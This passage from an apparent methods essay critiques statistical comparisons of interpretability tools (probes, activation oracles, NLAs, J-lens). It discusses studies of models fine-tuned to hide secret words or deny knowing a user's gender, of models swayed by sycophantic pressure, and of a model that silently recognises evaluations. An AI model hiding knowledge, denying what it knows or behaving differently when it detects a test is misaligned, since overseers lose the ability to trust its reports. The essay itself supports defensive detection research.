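where C(26, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 26. The lead of five percentage points is therefore suggestive but not significant at the usual 0.05 level. A common approximation compares (18 − 8)² / (18 + 8) = 3.85 with a chi-squared distribution and gives 0.0499, so it's best to choose the exact version in advance. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets would give about 0.24, because it ignores that the methods mostly succeed and fail on the same examples. With 400 examples and the same proportions, the exact *p* would be about 0.008.

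Comparing AUCs requires a different test, since they don't depend on individual decisions. A paired bootstrap draws examples with replacement, computes both AUCs on the same draw and records the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval.

Both procedures assume that the examples are independent. The shifted hint task has 1,196 responses but only 20 questions, or about 60 responses per question. If a method's errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the test is worth roughly

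1,196 / (1 + 59 × 0.3) ≈ 64

independent responses. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole questions, keeping all the responses to each one together. With 20 questions, even this interval is approximate.

### Choosing the best of many scores

If a researcher tests a probe at 32 layers and reports the best, luck raises the score. With 200 test examples and a true accuracy of 0.70 at every layer, each measured accuracy has a standard error of

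√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032

The highest of 32 independent normal values is on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the reported accuracy would be about 0.77. This inflation of 0.07 is close to an upper limit, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors. If the errors at every pair of layers had a 0.8 correlation, the inflation would be about 0.03. Even an inflation of 0.03 could determine which decoder scores higher in a comparison with a verbalizer tested at only one layer.

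Choosing the layer, prompt, pooling rule or seed on validation data removes this inflation. A small validation set still makes these choices unreliable, but that usually lowers the test score.

### Seeds, tasks and multiple comparisons

Training an attention probe or a verbalizer from a different random seed can change its score. If five runs have AUCs of 0.81, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88, the fair summary is the mean of 0.854 with a standard deviation of 0.027, rather than the best run. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so for a linear probe, varying the sample of training examples is more useful than varying the seed.

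Variation between seeds doesn't include the uncertainty from a limited test set. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, sparse coding on Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.79% over eight datasets and the linear probe 95.62%, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.04 points over three seeds. The difference looks reliable given these errors, but an accuracy near 95.7% on a test set of 1,000 examples also has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. Running more seeds wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, though a paired test could reduce it considerably.

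A claim that one method is better in general also needs a confidence interval over tasks. In an invented example, the differences between a probe and a monitor on seven tasks are 0.45, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02, −0.03, −0.06 and −0.10. Their mean is 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08. Because there are only seven tasks, the 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors either side of the mean, from −0.10 to 0.28. The median is only 0.02, because nearly all of the lead comes from two tasks. Ivanova and colleagues plot one standard error over their seven main tasks and warn that seven is a small sample.

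Counts of wins are weaker evidence than they look. If two equally good methods were compared on nine independent tasks, one of them would win at least six about half the time (*p* = 0.51). Sparse coding's six wins out of eight over the linear probe give *p* = 0.29. Such counts are weaker still when tasks share a target model or source data, because those tasks aren't fully independent.

Comparing each of three probes with each of four monitors on seven tasks takes 84 tests. If no real differences existed, about four would have *p*-values below 0.05. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the *p*-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its limit. For four tests with *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first two differences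 remain significant. Naming one main comparison before running the experiment avoids most of the correction.

The same problem can affect labels. For the task on reported confidence, Ivanova and colleagues tested five chains of thought for each of 179 maths puzzles and kept those that changed the model's confidence with *p* < 0.05 and a sufficiently large effect. Up to about 45 of the 895 chains could pass by chance, and the final test set has 88 chains. Many of the effects are probably real, since the 88 come from only 32 puzzles and chance results would be spread over more puzzles. But some of the labels may be noise, which would lower every method's score on a task where all were already near chance.

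## Checking published comparisons against a budget table

Published comparisons rarely list every budget in one place, so readers have to collect them from the main text, the appendices and sometimes another paper. A table with nine rows covers most of what readers need, and authors can use the same table to report their own comparisons.

| Item | What to record for each method | When it counts as equal |
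|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Labelled examples for training, validation, thresholds and choice of wording | Every method could use the same examples |
| Other training data | Labels from other tasks, unlabelled text, text from a stronger model | Same data, unless the claim is only about finished tools |
| Text seen | All text within reach, directly or through attention | Same text, including for a text-only baseline |
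| Positions and layers | Number and source of activation vectors, and the rule for choosing the layer | Same vectors, or same candidates and validation data |
| Trained parameters | Numbers fitted for this task and before it | Rarely equal, so a capacity control is needed |
| Tuning trials | Every combination of settings scored before the final choice | Same number, with none scored on the test set |
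| Attempts per item | Answers, samples or layers that could each count as correct | Same number |
| Running cost | Compute per example after training | Matters only for claims about practical use |
| Test conditions | Source of the examples, possible answers, scoring rule, uncertainty | Same items and same list of answers |

A row where the budgets differ is a problem only if the difference could explain the result. If the method with fewer labels wins, for instance, the difference makes the result stronger.

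Four published comparisons show how the table works in practice. Karvonen and colleagues compared activation oracles with logit-lens and sparse autoencoder pipelines on models trained to keep a secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compared oracles with linear probes on similar models. Sood's self-published post, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, compared NLA descriptions with linear probes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested probes, the J-lens and oracles on a model that signals when it recognises a test.

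| Item | Secret-keeping | Oracle blind spots | Influence on answers | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels | Similar: validation prompts | Unequal: about 1,700 for the probe, none for the oracle | Equal | Unequal: up to 1,606 related labels for the probes |
| Other training data | Unequal: a million examples for the oracle | Unequal: oracle only | Unequal: NLA only | Unequal |
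| Text seen | Equal: same prompts | Equal: same prompts | Equal | Equal |
| Positions and layers | Elsewhere | Partly equal: mean vector or all vectors | Equal: one vector | Unequal: one layer or 35 |
| Trained parameters | Unequal | Unequal: about 25,000 or 175 million | Unequal | Unequal |
| Tuning trials | Unequal: two questions or hand-optimised pipelines | Equal: fixed settings | Unclear: several probe sizes | Unequal: 10, 22 or 18 readouts |
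| Attempts per item | Elsewhere | Equal: one | Equal: one | Equal: one |
| Running cost | Unequal: one question or up to four steps | Unequal | Unequal | Unreported |
| Test conditions | Equal: same models | Unequal: six labels or an open answer | Equal: same split | Equal: same benchmarks |

"Elsewhere" means that the baseline's entry has to come from the earlier paper that supplied its scores.

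### Secret words and hidden constraints

The secret-keeping models come from *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (Cywiński and colleagues, 2025). Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B each hide one Taboo word. Other copies tailor their replies to the user's gender but deny knowing it. A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows a hidden constraint, such as an instruction about how to write. The prompt contains this constraint in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits.

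Karvonen and colleagues' oracle scored 21% on the Taboo word and 59% on the hidden constraint, compared with 4% and 52% for the best interpretability baselines. The best baselines on both tasks used the logit lens, and the best one on gender used a sparse autoencoder. All the baseline scores come from the earlier paper, whose pipelines had one to four steps and were optimised by hand for each task. The oracle answered one direct question, chosen from two using validation prompts. The baselines therefore had an advantage in task-specific tuning, although the oracle had one in general training.

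The lead on the hidden constraint is small. If the two scores came from separate sets of test items, each set would need about 390 independent items for a gap of seven percentage points to be significant. The lead on Taboo is much larger, but it comes from only 20 words. If the oracle always succeeded on some words and always failed on others, 21% would correspond to success on about four words and 4% to success on about one, which isn't a significant difference. Resampling whole words would therefore give a more reliable interval.

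The hidden constraint also needs a text-only control in which a language model gets the prompt and is told to decode the base64 string. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but anyone can decode base64, so this model might find the constraint without any activations.

An ordinary probe can't be used directly in the Taboo comparison, because it can only output answers it was trained on, and an investigator with a new secret-keeping model doesn't know which words to include. Training the probe only on that model's activations wouldn't work either, because they would all have the same label.

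A closed list of candidates would solve this. Suppose the investigator knows that the secret is one of the 20 Taboo words. The comparison could then work like this:

1. Ask the ordinary Gemma model to give hints about each word, with the word in its system prompt, and store the activations from the hints.
2. Train a linear probe with 20 classes on these activations.
3. Apply it to the secret-keeping models, which are new to both the probe and the oracle.
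4. Have the oracle and the logit lens rank the same 20 words from the same activations.

Guessing from a list of 20 words would score 5%. The existing 21% couldn't be reused, because choosing from the list is easier than naming a word without one. The gender task already has only two possible answers, so a probe trained on conversations that reveal the user's gender could be tested on it without changing the task.

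The existing comparison supports the conclusion that someone who already has the oracle can name these secrets more often with one question than with the earlier lens and autoencoder pipelines, at least on this set of words. It doesn't show that the oracle extracts more from an activation than a probe can. The 20-word test would be the most useful addition, because it would compare all three methods on the same activations and answers.

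### A word that the oracle stops reporting

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes probes. It uses 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). For each word, two copies give hints and two usually refuse. Within each pair, one copy was trained only on Taboo data and the other on an equal mixture of Taboo data and ordinary chat.

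The researchers then trained an oracle on activations from each copy, and a base oracle on activations from the original model. All the oracles had the same training texts and questions. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy to be especially good at finding "leaf", but the opposite happened. These are the results for copies that give hints and trained only on Taboo data:

| Oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
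|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A plausible explanation is that every activation from the "leaf" copy contained some trace of "leaf", whatever the text was about. Since that trace didn't help answer the training questions, the oracle could learn to ignore it.

A test with a copy that hides both "leaf" and "moon" supports this explanation. All the oracles read the same activations, and the researchers measured the average probability each gave to the two words when the copy was asked for a hint:

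| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a "leaf" copy | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on a "moon" copy | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Compared with the base oracle, each fine-tuned oracle lost the largest share of probability on its own word. The paper also states that the "moon" oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", but its figures show the reverse, so only the comparison with the base oracle supports a word-specific loss.

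The linear probes classified the mean activation over each reply as belonging to one of the five words or to the original model. Their accuracy was above 98% in every condition, compared with 17% for guessing. But activations from the same copies occurred in both the training and test folds, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy rather than the word. Accuracy was 100% even when every copy's reply was a fixed neutral sentence such as "I understand." The paper acknowledges this problem. It also reports that probes transferred strongly to copies trained under other conditions. This is better evidence, although the copies for each word still shared much of their training data.

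The base oracle gives more convincing evidence that the word was in the activations. It was right 94% of the time without labels for the hidden words, using the same activations and open question as the fine-tuned oracles.

The researchers also trained probes on the oracles' activations to test whether an oracle still represents a word it doesn't report. At layer 33, these probes identified the right word out of five about 93% of the time when the copies gave hints. Since the words were equally common, a probe with 93% accuracy must have been right on at least 65% of the examples of the oracle's own word.

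However, these probes read the average activation over the oracle's written answer. If an oracle always answered "tree" when the secret was "leaf", a probe could identify "leaf" from that wrong answer. According to the appendix, the subject's activations enter the oracle at layer 18. If so, earlier layers could carry information about the secret only through words the oracle had already written. Yet probes at layer 4 were about 98% accurate, so the written answers may explain much of the probes' success.

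Stronger evidence comes from removing the oracle's fine-tuned weights from layers 18 to 23, which raised the average probability of its own word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on the word. The information must still have been available to the oracle for the probability to rise, although each figure comes from only 20 examples.

The study justifies concluding that an oracle's failure to name a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent, and that training on a fine-tuned model can cause such failures. It can't show that probes are generally better than oracles, because the probes had labelled examples and a short list of answers. The most useful extra run would train the internal probe on copies that give hints, using the token just before the oracle names a word, and test it on copies that refuse.

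### Whether pressure changed the answer

Sood audited two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, to see whether an NLA's description reveals that outside pressure changed a model's answer. Each model answered a question once without pressure and once with it. The pressure was a user's stated opinion, a claim that most people chose a certain option, or a series of examples that all had the same answer letter. A trial counted as swayed if the answer changed to the option the pressure favoured.

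The NLA and the probe read the same activation, from the last token of the prompt with pressure. Sood trained a word-frequency classifier on the NLA's descriptions and a linear probe on the activations. Both used the same labels and five folds, with all trials about a given claim kept in one fold. This is the closest match of the four comparisons.

The descriptions revealed the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 on survey questions about opinions. Where it could be measured, they revealed the direction of the pressure with an AUC of 0.81 or more. They were much worse at revealing whether the pressure had changed the answer:

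| Pressure | Description | Answer alone | Probe | Probe on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 | 0.490 |
| A claim about what most people chose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 | 0.765 |

The post reports that the probe leads the descriptions by 0.06 to 0.28 across its datasets. It also gives margins of 0.068 and 0.288 for the two kinds of pressure in the table, which don't quite match the scores. On a separate sycophancy dataset, the descriptions did much better, with AUCs of 0.829 to 0.920. Sood considers that dataset an easier test because it has only 32 distinct claims and pressure changed 47% of the answers.

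The probe may have learned something simpler than whether the pressure worked. In every swayed trial, the final answer matches the option that the pressure favoured. Suppose each question has four options, the pressure favours each equally often, and the model keeps its answer if the pressure agrees with it. The claim about what most people chose swayed Qwen in 23% of trials. The final answer would then match the pressure in those trials and in the 25% where the model already agreed. A method that checked only for a match would flag every swayed trial and 25/77, or 32%, of the others. Its AUC would be

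½ (1 + 1 − 0.32) = 0.84

This is close to the probe's 0.859, although such a method has no information about what the model would have answered without pressure. The descriptions often contain both the direction of the pressure and the answer, but a linear classifier on word frequencies can't easily detect whether the two agree. So some of the probe's lead could come from the classifier's limitations rather than from information missing from the descriptions.

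Sood suggests that the NLA omits this information because its training doesn't reward including it. To test this, he took 200 descriptions for each NLA and added a true statement about whether the pressure had worked. The reconstructor did no better with the true statement than with a false one, and it did worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. This fits his explanation, but the test used the sycophancy dataset, where the descriptions already predicted the outcome well. The added sentences may also have been too unlike the NLA's usual descriptions for the reconstructor to use.

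The post also tested a language-model judge by adding an unusual word to every description of a swayed trial. Given one swayed and one unswayed description at a time, the judge picked the right one in 43.0% of pairs for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where chance is 50%. Sood concludes that the judge can miss a perfect signal. But the judge had no labelled examples, so even if it detected the word, it could not determine which class the word marked. The word-frequency classifier would have learned this from its labels.

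The audit supports the claim that, for these two NLAs, a linear probe can predict the swayed label better than a word-frequency classifier given one description. Sood rightly warns that this doesn't make probes better monitors, since the probes were trained for this exact question. The best additional run would use only trials in which the final answer is the one the pressure favored. Both methods would then have to distinguish trials where the model changed its answer from trials where it already agreed.

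### Ten probes, a lens and an oracle on unspoken test awareness

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without saying so in their reasoning, which leaves researchers without labels for training or checking a detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* creates these labels by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognises an evaluation, but not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. When the system prompt said that the model wasn't being evaluated, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of replies on every dataset tested.

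The researchers built all the methods on the original model, so none of them learned what the symbol meant. They used these methods to predict the symbol from activations at 11 points in the conversation. The strongest results generally came from the last token before the model's reasoning. The table shows median AUCs at that point over four benchmarks:

| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe: 16 pairs of prompts about testing and deployment | 0.485 |
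| Probe: 4 of those pairs | 0.553 |
| Probe: one pair from Anthropic | 0.555 |
| Probe: one pair written for this study | 0.445 |
| Probe: remarks that a question looks like a test, difference in means | 0.642 |
| Probe: the same remarks, softmax classifier | 0.477 |
| Probe: remarks that the user intends to test the model, difference in means | 0.519 |
| Probe: the same remarks, softmax classifier | 0.542 |
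| Probe: either kind of remark, difference in means | 0.661 |
| Probe: either kind of remark, softmax classifier | 0.635 |
| J-lens, word list from earlier work | 0.531 |
| J-lens, best of 22 readouts | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle, best of 18 readouts | 0.632 |
| Same model without oracle training, best of 18 readouts | 0.580 |

The first four probes are differences in means between prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". The other six were trained on sentences that a language-model judge labelled in the original model's reasoning.

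The researchers chose layers differently for each family. For every probe and position, they picked the layer with the highest AUC on held-out judge labels from the original model, then used it unchanged on all four benchmarks. For the J-lens, they averaged over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from earlier work. For the oracle, they tried layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth and reported the combination of layer and question that scored best on the test benchmarks, which used the layer at 75%.

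The probes' layers were therefore chosen without test labels, but the best probe, the best lens readout and the best oracle readout were all chosen with them. These were picked from 10, 22 and 18 candidates respectively, so their scores are inflated by different amounts. The researchers also give the untrained model the same choice of 18 readouts, which is a useful control for the oracle. The oracle leads the untrained model by only 0.05 when each uses its own best readout, compared with 0.27 when both use the oracle's best readout.

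Another control for the probes applies the same layer-selection procedure to 12 neutral directions. The median of their 95th-percentile AUCs across the four benchmarks was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. This is a strict threshold, because a direction would have to do unusually well on several benchmarks at once to reach it. Still, the comparison shows that an AUC of 0.66 isn't strong evidence that a probe detects evaluation awareness.

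Results on the individual benchmarks also make it hard to rank the methods:

| Best readout | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| J-lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 |

WildChat contains real conversations with users, and BBH contains reasoning problems. The other two benchmarks use harmful requests with cues that may suggest a test. A different method scores highest on each of the first three benchmarks, but only the probe's lead on BBH is clear. On the other two of those three, the 95% intervals of the top two methods overlap. No method does well on the fourth benchmark. On BBH, whether the prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could score well there by detecting the prompt's format. Without BBH, the median scores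 are 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the J-lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

The label may also fit some probes better than others. The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model wrote that the question looked like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42). It was less common where the model wrote that the user might be intending to test it, appearing on about 11% of those prompts and 24% of the others. The symbol therefore largely doesn't track what probes trained on remarks about the user's intent were meant to detect.

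These readouts, built without examples of the symbol, don't predict it reliably across the four benchmarks, but the results don't show that the activations lack the information or that one family of methods is best. The most helpful additional run would train a linear probe on the symbol itself, with separate prompts for training and testing, and compare it with a word-frequency classifier on the same split. If the probe did much better than both the classifier and the existing readouts, the activations would contain a usable signal that those readouts miss.
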